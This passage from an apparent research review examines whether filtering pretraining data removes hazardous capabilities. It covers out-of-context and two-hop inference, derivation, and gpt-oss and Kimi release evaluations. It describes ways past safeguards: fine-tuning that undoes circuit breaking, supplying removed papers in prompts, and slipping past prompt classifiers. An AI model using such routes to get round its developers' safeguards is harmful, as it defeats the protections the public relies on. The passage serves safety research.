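The hints in these experiments were also far denser than real ones would be. Every training example concerned one of five hidden cities, and each city always had the same code name. If the 5,045 examples for Paris were scattered through a corpus of 410 million documents, only about one document in 81,000 would contain one. Real traces of a filtered subject would also lack a shared label linking them. Only the mixture task removes the label, and it produced some of the weakest results, even though all its examples had the same format.

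Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to reason this way about anything dangerous, because that would require much more complex reasoning. They expected the variety of pretraining data to make inference harder in one respect, since most documents are irrelevant, but thought it might also help. They did not look for the smallest number of examples that would work, so their experiments don't establish a density below which hints are safe.

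Hints may not follow the threshold that Gu and colleagues found for invented biographies. Memorising one person's birthday improves very few of a model's predictions, whereas learning a rule that explains ten thousand documents improves its predictions on all of them. The rule may therefore be worth learning even if no single document is worth memorising. The coin task is consistent with this, because the model learns the coin's bias even though no individual flip matters. It is not known whether the same is true of sparse hints in a real corpus.

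The paired pretraining runs provide some indirect evidence, because a filtered model's score reflects anything it inferred. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored at chance on the cloze test, so whatever it inferred from the remaining text was evidently too little for this test to detect. However, even training directly on the material had raised the score by only 12 points. Hints would presumably have raised it by less, and noise could hide a small gain.

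### Recognising an example from its description

A filter may also leave a general description of something while removing every example of it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model can connect the two. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained.

The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin again answers in German, Albatross answers only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' conversations. The researchers then showed each model a conversation with replies in one chatbot's style, presented as the model's own, and asked the model for its name.

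After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o identified itself as Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It had already given that name 49% of the time before seeing any replies, so the replies account for only part of this result. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

Their second experiment is more relevant to filtering. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o to behave like Axolotl in seven rounds, using replies with a steadily higher share of words beginning with vowels. A copy of the model that had already trained on the descriptions of the chatbots reached an average of 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while a copy without that earlier training needed all seven. With GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

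If this generalises, descriptions that survive a filter could make a model quicker to retrain even when they don't raise its test scores. A developer who looked only at scores before retraining would then underestimate the effect of the leftover text. However, an experiment on one chatbot with an odd habit is limited evidence for this. It is also unclear how the descriptions helped, since GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Axolotl in the early rounds and less likely later, while its behaviour kept improving.

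### Joining two separate facts

Many useful conclusions need only two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can combine two facts learned from different documents. They invented 693 sets of facts. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on many paraphrases of each fact. For 450 of the sets, the training data also showed the two facts combined, so that the models could learn to combine them. They tested the models on the other 243 sets, with questions such as which city Russ's spouse was born in.

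The models recalled each fact almost perfectly. They usually answered the combined question correctly if they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance if they had to answer at once. Balesni and colleagues tried two fixes on Llama, and neither worked. One forced the model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, so that it could look them up in the right order. The other trained its internal activity to represent the spouse's name partway through the question.

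Models could, however, answer at once when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one of the facts was real and came from pretraining. For instance, after learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama could sometimes say who created her favourite language. Across 63 types of question, it got about 20% right, compared with about 65% when asked for the real facts alone. It therefore connected the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it knew both. The food questions in the city experiment also combine a newly inferred fact with one from pretraining.

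Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from how a model stores the linking item. When it learns who Russ's spouse is, it learns to output "Hay", but it needs "Hay" as an input to find Hay's birthplace. Its internal representation of a word it is about to produce may not work as an input. Writing the name down solves the problem by turning the output into an input. They admit that this doesn't explain why one real fact makes such a difference.

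Balesni and colleagues cared most about answers without written steps because they wanted to know whether people can monitor a model's reasoning by reading it. Their negative result does little to support an argument that a model lacks a capability, because current models routinely write out long reasoning before they answer, and an attacker would let them. That argument depends on whether the model has learned both facts. If neither fact is hazardous by itself, a filter has probably left both in the training data.

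Testers also have difficulty establishing that a model inferred an answer if it might have read that answer in its training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues address this problem in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. One of their questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without knowing her birth year, because the actress and the country often appear together. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. Anyone testing whether a filtered model has reconstructed a fact would need the same precaution to avoid mistaking recall of text that the filter missed for inference.

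The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Balesni and colleagues note that the gap between answering at once and answering with written steps may be shrinking as models grow, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini in the abduction experiments. The failures are therefore weak evidence about newer and larger models, but the successes probably still hold.

### Planting hints before pretraining

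The filtering studies removed text without tracking which hints remained, and the inference studies introduced hints after pretraining. An experiment could combine the two by filtering a subject from a corpus, leaving in a known number of hints, pretraining models of several sizes on the result, and testing whether they can infer the missing information.

Invented subjects would make this much easier to control. Suppose researchers make up two hundred sports, each with its own rules, and generate match reports that follow the rules without stating them. They add the rulebook and the match reports for some of the sports to an ordinary pretraining corpus, only the match reports for others, and nothing at all for the rest. A single pretraining run then covers all three conditions. If S is the model's average score on questions about the rules in each condition, the degree of reconstruction is

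R = (S_hints − S_nothing) / (S_rulebook − S_nothing).

R is 0 if training on the match reports did not raise the model's score on the rules, and 1 if it raised the score as much as training on the rulebook did. Subtracting the score for sports absent from the training data removes the effect of lucky guesses and of anything the model could infer from sport in general.

The number of match reports should range from a handful to several thousand per sport, because existing experiments are least realistic in the density of their hints. Some hidden rules should have a familiar form, such as a goal that counts for four points, and others should involve an idea that no real sport uses. If models can infer only the familiar rules, that would support Wang and colleagues' hypothesis and strengthen the case for filters that remove a whole subject. The researchers should ask every question both with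 and without written reasoning, since an argument that a model lacks a capability has to cover both.

Rathi and Radford's series of models is a natural template for choosing model sizes, but they could use question-and-answer tests only on the largest models, because the smaller ones did too badly even without filtering. In the sports experiment, the denominator of R would be close to zero for a model that cannot answer questions about a rulebook it has read. The series would have to start at a size where reading the rulebook clearly improves the answers and go up to the largest size the budget allows.

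Researchers could also use the same models to settle the question raised by Imran and colleagues' second experiment. They could fine-tune each model on the missing rulebooks and count the tokens it needs to learn the rules of a sport that its training data covered only in match reports, compared with a sport that the data never mentioned. If the model needs fewer tokens for the sport with match reports, hints make a filter less durable even where R is zero.

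A low R at every model size tested would support the claim that a filtered model cannot infer the missing material, at least for the densities in the experiment. If R rose with size, developers of larger models would have to remove hints as well as statements, and would lose more harmless text. A low R would not show that the same holds for facts about real pathogens or real software. Those facts follow partly from general science and engineering, which a filter deliberately keeps, while the rules of an invented sport are arbitrary and follow from nothing else in the corpus.

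## Adjacent knowledge and information supplied at the time of use

Real hazardous facts follow partly from general science, so a model might work some of them out even if a filter had removed every statement of them and the scattered hints that out-of-context reasoning relies on. It could also read them in a document that a user or a search tool puts in its prompt. Both could happen with no hazardous documents in the training data, so a filter that caught more of those documents would not prevent either.

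### Deriving what the filter removed

According to the argument for derivation, a filtered model that reasons well enough should be able to rediscover hazardous techniques it never read about. People first discovered every known hazardous technique without having read about it, using the general biology or chemistry of their day and their ability to reason. Developers leave that kind of general knowledge and reasoning ability in a filtered model because they make it useful.

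*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes observed information, latent information and higher-order concepts. Observed information appears explicitly in the training data. Latent information does not, but a model can derive it from the information that does. Higher-order concepts are the broader ideas and abilities that a model forms by combining such information. A filter deletes observed information, but it removes latent information only if the developer also deletes the information from which a model could derive it.

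The usual reply is that much hazardous knowledge can't be worked out from adjacent knowledge. The original discoverers spent much of their time in laboratories, finding out things that no theory predicts. Pottery is a harmless example. A chemist who has never made a pot could work out that a glaze needs silica to form glass and something else to lower the melting point, but not which firing schedule keeps a particular glaze from cracking on a particular clay. Potters learn that by firing test tiles and writing down what worked, and a chemist without their notes would have to fire test tiles of her own.

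*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar distinction, between arbitrary and systematic facts, from Kalai and Vempala's theoretical work on why language models make things up. A model has to observe an arbitrary fact, such as the year a novel came out, whereas a systematic fact, such as which of two decimals is larger, follows from rules. Kalai and Vempala's theory covers arbitrary facts and assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model then has almost no chance of producing a true statement it hasn't seen, whatever the learning algorithm. A developer who filters training data would like hazardous details to be arbitrary in this sense.

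Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that scientific discoveries fall somewhere in between. What a model has read makes some unseen statements more plausible than others without settling whether they are true. They call these statements the frontier and assume that each has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. When a model generates statements from the frontier, the expected ratio of true ones to false ones then lies between

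α / (1 − α) and β / (1 − β).

If every frontier statement had a 10% chance of being true, the model would produce one discovery for every nine falsehoods, and the training data alone would not be enough to tell them apart. Someone trying to rebuild a removed technique this way would get a list of candidates and would still need a way to test them.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested this in practice by training models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with specified properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a specified pattern of regulatory activity. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and only exact matches counted. The models found some of these answers, so a language model can sometimes arrive at a real scientific result it has never read.

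It is less clear how far this applies to a filtered model, because the researchers had first trained their models on data from the target field. A hazard filter is meant to remove that data and leave only the neighbouring fields. Training on another field helped only when the researchers combined it with data from the target field, which is mildly encouraging for filtering.

The models also made more discoveries when more of the training set consisted of "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once. The explanation comes from a standard statistical method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a naturalist sees many species only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen. Likewise, a well-calibrated model trained on many monofacts should give more probability to statements outside its training data, and some of those will be true.

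The documents that a filter misses could include thousands of papers on thousands of different details. Gu and colleagues' work on invented biographies suggested that a model would memorise little from such papers. Uzunoglu and colleagues' account suggests that the papers could still make the model more likely to guess at further details, both correctly and incorrectly. But their training sets were far more concentrated than missed papers scattered through a web corpus, so the effect might be too small to notice.

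### Facts and procedures come from different documents

To derive an answer, a model also needs methods it can apply to new cases. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigated where these methods come from by studying two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The factual questions covered things such as the height of the tallest mountain, and the mathematical ones involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation. Ideally, the researchers would have measured a document's influence by deleting it, training the model again and comparing the answers. That is impossible for millions of documents, so they used influence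 functions, which estimate the effect mathematically from the finished model.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer among the 500 most influential documents | Mathematical questions with the answer among them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample that contained answers to individual steps, but these documents had little influence. The influential documents showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers. For the slope questions, they included a short JavaScript function and a worked exam problem. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, whereas each factual question mostly depended on its own set of documents.

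This supports the idea that filtering removes facts more easily than skills, because the procedures came from a wide range of code and mathematics that every developer wants to keep. In this study, the question-and-answer site StackExchange supplied ten times as many of the most influential documents for the mathematical questions as would be expected from random sampling.

Whether the model can then recover the facts depends on the information available to the methods. A question about the slope of a line includes both points, so the model needs only a formula it has seen many times. The experiment shows that models can apply a familiar procedure to new inputs, but not that they can devise an unfamiliar one or supply a measurement they weren't given.

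Another reason for caution is that the 5 million documents were a sample of the training data, which may have excluded the documents that most influenced the mathematical answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, since the influential documents they did find were so obviously relevant. They also left out the data used for fine-tuning. They found that the answers to factual questions often appeared in documents in languages other than English, such as Spanish or Portuguese, which a filter using English keywords would miss.

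### Language models that know nothing after 1930

A more direct test of derivation would be to train a model only on text from before a certain date and see whether it can make later discoveries. Several groups have built such models, mostly for historical research, but the results published so far provide little evidence about whether the models can do this.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. (Radford also worked on filtering medical text by token.) They propose asking such models to come up with inventions made after the cutoff, such as the helicopter that Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computing machine that Turing described in 1936. They present this as a plan and give no results.

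Researchers tested whether language models trained only on text from before the computer age could learn to program from examples. They put several short Python functions in the prompt, asked for a new one and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models did far worse than models of the same design trained on modern web text, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

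That suggests some understanding of what it means to reverse an operation. But the model could do this only because someone had supplied the encoder, so the result reflects learning from a prompt as much as deriving something from general knowledge.

Another project came closer to testing discovery. Its model, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was first trained on text from before 1900. It was then trained with reinforcement learning to reason about experimental results that nineteenth-century physics cannot explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation.

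This falls short of a rediscovery of modern physics. According to the description of a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the training data for the project's standard base model included some text from after 1900. Reinforcement learning rewards some answers over others, so rewards from a judge with knowledge of modern physics could also have given the model hints. More importantly, the prompt included experimental observations that physicists had needed laboratories to obtain, and the model only had to explain them. Even if no later physics had leaked in, success would show only that a model can theorise from evidence that somebody else collected.

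A clear failure would not prove much either, because these models are too weak to be a good test of whether a strong model could rebuild a missing field. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. The model scored 27.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6%. Some of the difference comes from questions about things unknown in 1913, and some from badly scanned books.

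These projects also had trouble keeping later text out. Levine and colleagues screened their corpus for anachronisms, but the finished model still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues removed modern library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, and still describe complete removal as a challenge. Part of the problem is specific to old books, which acquire new introductions and wrong dates. But a date such as the end of 1930 is about as clear a boundary as a filter could have, and far clearer than a boundary around hazardous biology.

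Later knowledge can also enter a model after pretraining. To train talkie to converse, Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge its answers, and after this training an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting only answers whose words all came from a historical source passage or a short list of common function words. Any developer who uses an unfiltered model to write or grade a filtered model's post-training data runs the same risk, and facts can get in this way as easily as style.

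### How wide the filter has to be

A developer can make a hazardous conclusion harder to derive by removing more of the surrounding science. If a model could reach the conclusion by several chains of reasoning, the filter has to remove at least one link from each. Little useful knowledge is lost if all the chains depend on the same obscure measurement that has few other uses. But if one chain consists entirely of textbook chemistry, the developer can break it only by removing some of that chemistry.

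Each further widening of a filter therefore removes more useful material than the last. The first documents removed are mostly about the hazard itself. The next are about related organisms or reactions, and are also useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. Eventually the filter removes material that students need, and the model becomes useless for much of biology or chemistry. Anthropic has reported this trade-off from its own attempts at filtering.

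The trade-off probably gets worse as models improve, because a model that reasons better can work out more of the missing information through longer chains of inference. A filter wide enough for one model may be too narrow for its successor. O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly broad keyword list and lost little general performance, but even their unfiltered models could answer only about half of the proxy questions. Models that weak could not have derived much, so the result doesn't show how wide a filter for a strong reasoner would have to be.

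The protection that filtering offers also depends on the subject. In biology, a model that produces ten plausible answers needs somebody with a laboratory to find the right one. In cybersecurity, the missing details are often inside the program under attack. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps, could read the code, run it and test an idea in seconds. It could learn from the results even if nobody had written them up before. Hazardous knowledge may consist of contingent detail in both subjects, but filtering out that detail offers much less protection where the model can find it itself.

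### Putting the missing text in the prompt

Language models can use information in a prompt even if they never trained on it, an ability known as in-context learning. A user who has the right paper can put it in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to derive anything.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning is an unreliable way to control what a model can do, because someone can put the forgotten knowledge back in the prompt. The model can then behave as though it had never forgotten it, which the paper calls "ununlearning". The argument covers even exact unlearning, which produces a model equivalent to one that never trained on the data in question. The paper concludes that developers will also need to filter content while the model is in use. The same argument applies to pretraining filters, because exact unlearning is supposed to produce the same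 model as perfect filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their own models. They took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about them. Their instructions set three requirements:

- each question had a single right answer, which an expert would know without the abstract;
- a non-expert would find the question hard without the abstract;
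- a non-expert would find it trivial with the abstract.

They then gave the 1,000 questions to each model twice, once alone (closed-book) and once with the relevant abstract (open-book).

Both the filtered models and the unfiltered baseline did well in the open-book test. But circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on the subject, made the filtered models less likely to answer correctly even when they were given the answer. This makes sense because a model needs the same internal activity to read about a subject as to recall it.

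An attacker can get past both defences by first fine-tuning the model, which undoes the circuit breaking, and then giving it the abstract, which supplies what the filter removed. None of the models O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood this combination.

The fine-tuning might not require hazardous text. In an earlier test on models with circuit-breaking but no data filtering, training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to restore the biology scores. If the same training also restored a model's ability to understand text about the subject, an attacker would need only a general text collection and the relevant paper.

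But the open-book test was easy by design. If a non-expert finds a question trivial once he has the abstract, he gains nothing by asking a model. A harder test would supply whole papers and ask for something a non-expert could not do with them, such as reconciling two methods or explaining why a harmless experiment failed. Filtering might still help on such a test, because a model that never learned a field's vocabulary could be worse at using the field's papers. But a model with a search tool can look up the vocabulary too. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models on these tasks would show how much protection filtering still provides.

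### Whether the model adds anything to a search engine

In their 2025 paper, O'Brien and colleagues gave a reason not to worry too much about attacks through search tools. If a model can find the dangerous information by searching, a person can use the same search tool without the model. The relevant quantity is the model's uplift, which for a particular person and harm is

uplift = P(success with search and the model) − P(success with search alone).

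O'Brien and colleagues expected the two probabilities to be close. That is a reasonable guess for a chatbot that finds a passage and repeats it, and the open-book test measures little more than this ability.

Kyle O'Brien, the paper's first author, withdrew the argument in autumn 2026. He said that he had based it too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025 and had failed to anticipate what came next. He gave his own work as a counterexample. He knows how to program, so he doesn't lack the information, but he still gains a great deal from agents that run his experiments day and night. He now thinks that filtering is insufficient for open-weight models and that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models improve. He also worries that the paper was too optimistic about filtering.

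His reassessment is convincing on the main point. An agent can read hundreds of papers, compare their methods, write the analysis software and diagnose what went wrong. These abilities raise the first probability in the formula, even if every fact the agent uses came from a search the person could have done. They also depend on general code and reasoning that a hazard filter does not remove.

One researcher's experience doesn't establish how large the effect is. Agents are at their best in programming, where they can do most of the job and check their code by running it. Making a biological weapon also requires physical work with living material, which a software agent can't do. But O'Brien is an expert in his own field, and a novice might gain more from an agent than he does.

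An inability argument therefore needs a second comparison, in addition to the one between the filtered model and an unfiltered one. The developer would have to give the filtered model a search tool and good agent software, and test whether people who use the model do substantially better at a suitable proxy task than people who have only the search tool. If they do, the claim of inability is false, however little the model knows by itself.

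### When the developer controls the tools

The case for filtering is stronger when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can then decide which sources the search tool may return, screen prompts and answers, and give different users access to different material. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use supplied information is useful in this setting. A provider could connect the model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users, such as vetted vaccine researchers, and offer the same model without the database to everyone else, including anonymous customers.

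The filter would be redundant if a company had perfect safeguards to stop its model from finding and using hazardous documents, because the same safeguards could stop an unfiltered model from answering hazardous questions. But O'Brien and colleagues expect the classifiers that screen prompts to miss some attacks.

When a classifier misses an attack, what the model knows still matters. A short, well-disguised question may be enough with an unfiltered model, but an attacker using a filtered model also has to put the source material in the prompt. Several pages of technical virology should be easier for a classifier to recognise than a disguised question. If, to use invented numbers, the classifier missed 5% of disguised questions but only 1% of prompts containing such pages, filtering would cut the share of attempts that succeed by a factor of five.

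The benefit shrinks if attackers can try as often as they like, or if they can disguise both the question and the pages they supply. It also shrinks as models get better at deriving missing knowledge, because a strong reasoner may need only a few sentences of the missing material where a weaker one needs the whole paper. The company would have to keep testing how much supplied text its latest model needs and whether its classifiers can detect that amount.

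A safety case of this kind would be a control argument in which filtering is one of several safeguards, so developers can't use it for open-weight models.

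## Released models whose developers filtered the data

Most filtered models are experiments that few people will use. A company that filters the data for a commercial model also has to decide how much to rely on the filter when judging whether the model is safe to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all faced this decision and have disclosed very different amounts about it.

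### Anthropic's attempt to stay below a threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy requires these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled out this capability for previous models. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the capability.

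A participant in an online discussion in early 2026 said that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related text out of Opus 4's training data to keep the model below this threshold. The claim is second-hand and came without figures. If it is right, Anthropic wanted the filter to support something close to an inability argument, but the evidence was too weak to rule out the capability. The filter may still have helped, since an unfiltered Opus 4 might have clearly crossed the threshold.

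Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company had decided against filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. He said the main attraction of filtering is that nobody would have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen parameters if the model didn't know the subject. However, Anthropic found that removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what its models could do, and removing more had mixed results. Wei thought that further research could have improved those results, but that an effective filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. He doubted that the reduction in risk would be worth the loss to science.

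He also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of data too, and did not get enough assurance from it. The company preferred Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers. Wei's reason was that the company can adapt them to different threats and update them when someone finds a new jailbreak. Changing a pretraining filter, by contrast, means training the model again.

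Wei's account seems to conflict with the fairly encouraging results of the paired pretraining runs that Anthropic published in August 2025, partly because the two addressed different questions. The paired runs measured whether filtering lowered the multiple-choice scores of models that knew very little to begin with. Wei was concerned with whether a frontier model could still help someone build a weapon, including when it had tools. A filter could easily remove a third of a weak model's margin over chance and still leave a strong model above the threshold.

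It is unclear how much evidence Wei had for his conclusions. Some participants in the discussion noticed that he often wrote about what Anthropic expected or what a better filter would probably require. He reported only two findings about how the filters affected the models: narrow filtering had a small effect, and broad filtering had a mixed one. He gave no numbers for either.

Kyle O'Brien replied that such accounts are useful but leave important questions open. He asked how the loss of dangerous capabilities compared with the loss of related knowledge, and whether the filter was a simple list of banned terms or had several stages. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or required an agent to carry out a task, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments Wei described or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

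One of his questions, about what developers put in place of the documents they delete, bears on Wei's worry about science. O'Brien said that his team replaced the flagged documents with extra general biology, and that this prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic used unrelated text instead, some of the loss Wei described may have come from having less biology in the corpus overall. That could explain part of the disagreement, though O'Brien's models were far weaker than Anthropic's and had less knowledge of advanced biology to lose.

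O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid much of the trade-off. A company could pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. Almost everyone would use the first. The company would train the second on the removed text and offer it only to registered users, such as biologists. This would work if few legitimate users need the dangerous knowledge, which is plausible for weapons-related virology. But the company would have to protect the second version from theft, and the first could still use search tools and supplied papers. The proposal would reduce the drawbacks of filtering, but it wouldn't strengthen the case that a filtered model lacks the dangerous capability.

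Wei's preference for classifiers is reasonable for a company that runs its own models. It also means that Anthropic is relying on a control argument. A thief who copied the model's parameters could run it without the classifiers. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model could do the same, which is why O'Brien still saw a need for filtering the training data of open-weight models.

### OpenAI's reused filter

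OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the model card, which states that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The company reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model.

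The filter that OpenAI reused from GPT-4o might be inadequate for gpt-oss, even if it was good enough for GPT-4o. OpenAI could monitor how people used GPT-4o and block their accounts, so the filter only had to be one of several safeguards. But anyone who downloads gpt-oss can retrain it and run it without monitoring. The passage Goldman quotes gives the filter's purpose and origin, but not its recall or how much text it removed.

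In addition to filtering the data, OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking before its release. For biology, they trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both subjects. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

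This was a harder test than asking a filtered model multiple-choice questions, because it combined retraining with a search tool. But o3 and the retrained gpt-oss differed in much more than their exposure to weapons-related text, so comparing them doesn't show how much the filter contributed. A smaller or less capable model could have fallen short of o3 even without a filter.

OpenAI also argued only in relative terms, that the worst version of gpt-oss it could produce would not add much to the risk from existing models. That may be a sensible basis for a release, but it depends on o3 being safe enough and on OpenAI's researchers being at least as good at retraining as a real attacker. An inability argument would have needed an absolute limit on what the retrained model could do.

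### Moonshot's comparison with and without the data

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The company published the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

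During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the improvement came from security-related text in the general midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

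Moonshot then measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeds if it makes the program run code of the model's choosing within three attempts. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a version trained without the data removal solved 90.5%.

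*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more scores on this test, 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival developer DeepSeek. A table in IT之家's Chinese news report on the release, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, lists a fifth score, 57.1% for another open model, GLM-5.3. All five scores are whole multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has only 21 tasks.

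| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without data removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

If so, removing the data lowered the score by only two tasks. Suppose the unfiltered version solved everything the released model solved, plus two more tasks. If the two versions were equally good, there would still be a one in four chance that the unfiltered version was the one to solve both of those tasks. Moonshot's figures are therefore consistent with the removal having had no effect. The scores would also fit a test with 42 tasks, but even a difference of four tasks out of 42 could easily be chance.

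The test might also understate the effect, because both versions scored near the top and had three attempts at each task. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of s would correspond to a success rate per attempt of

p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/3).

That gives about 54% for the unfiltered version and 42% for the released one, a somewhat larger relative drop than in the headline scores. A larger set of harder tasks would give a much better measurement.

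The released model solved ten more tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3, an improvement far too large to be luck. The unfiltered version solved twelve more than Kimi K3, so about five-sixths of the gain remained after the security data was removed. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it while general coding ability keeps improving. Moonshot's figures strongly support the claim that filtering doesn't stop the growth, at least for this filter. It is less certain that the filter slowed the growth, because the filtered and unfiltered versions differed by only two tasks.

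The experiment is also a poor guide to what pretraining filters can do. K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, so Moonshot apparently removed the material only from the data for later stages, after the model had learned whatever K3's pretraining data contained about security. Rathi and Radford's filter was much less effective when they introduced it partway through training, and Moonshot introduced its filter even later.

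### Who tested the Kimi models

The Indian Express reported at the time of the announcement that nobody had independently verified Moonshot's results. After the weights came out, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis tested the model itself. Colville reports that K3.1 Pro had the highest cybersecurity scores of any open-weight model and never refused a question on safety grounds. These results confirm that the released model is good at hacking, but they can't show whether the filter made it worse at hacking, because that would require comparing it with the unfiltered version.

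The British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested the previous model, K3, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, which gives credit for partial progress towards an attack. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In one of ten attempts, K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

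K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, according to the table in IT之家. The score may not be directly comparable with the institutes' figure for K3, because differences in software and settings can change results considerably, but it is consistent with Moonshot's internal test. No government assessment of K3.1 Pro appears to have come out by early November 2026.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that rarely gets a security review. It did not claim that filtering had made the model incapable of hacking.

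The argument about defenders deserves to be taken seriously, but the release rule allows open models to become more dangerous every few months, because closed models keep improving. The rule also treats closed and open models with the same abilities as equally risky, although only a closed model's developer can screen requests or withdraw the model. UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' abilities, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

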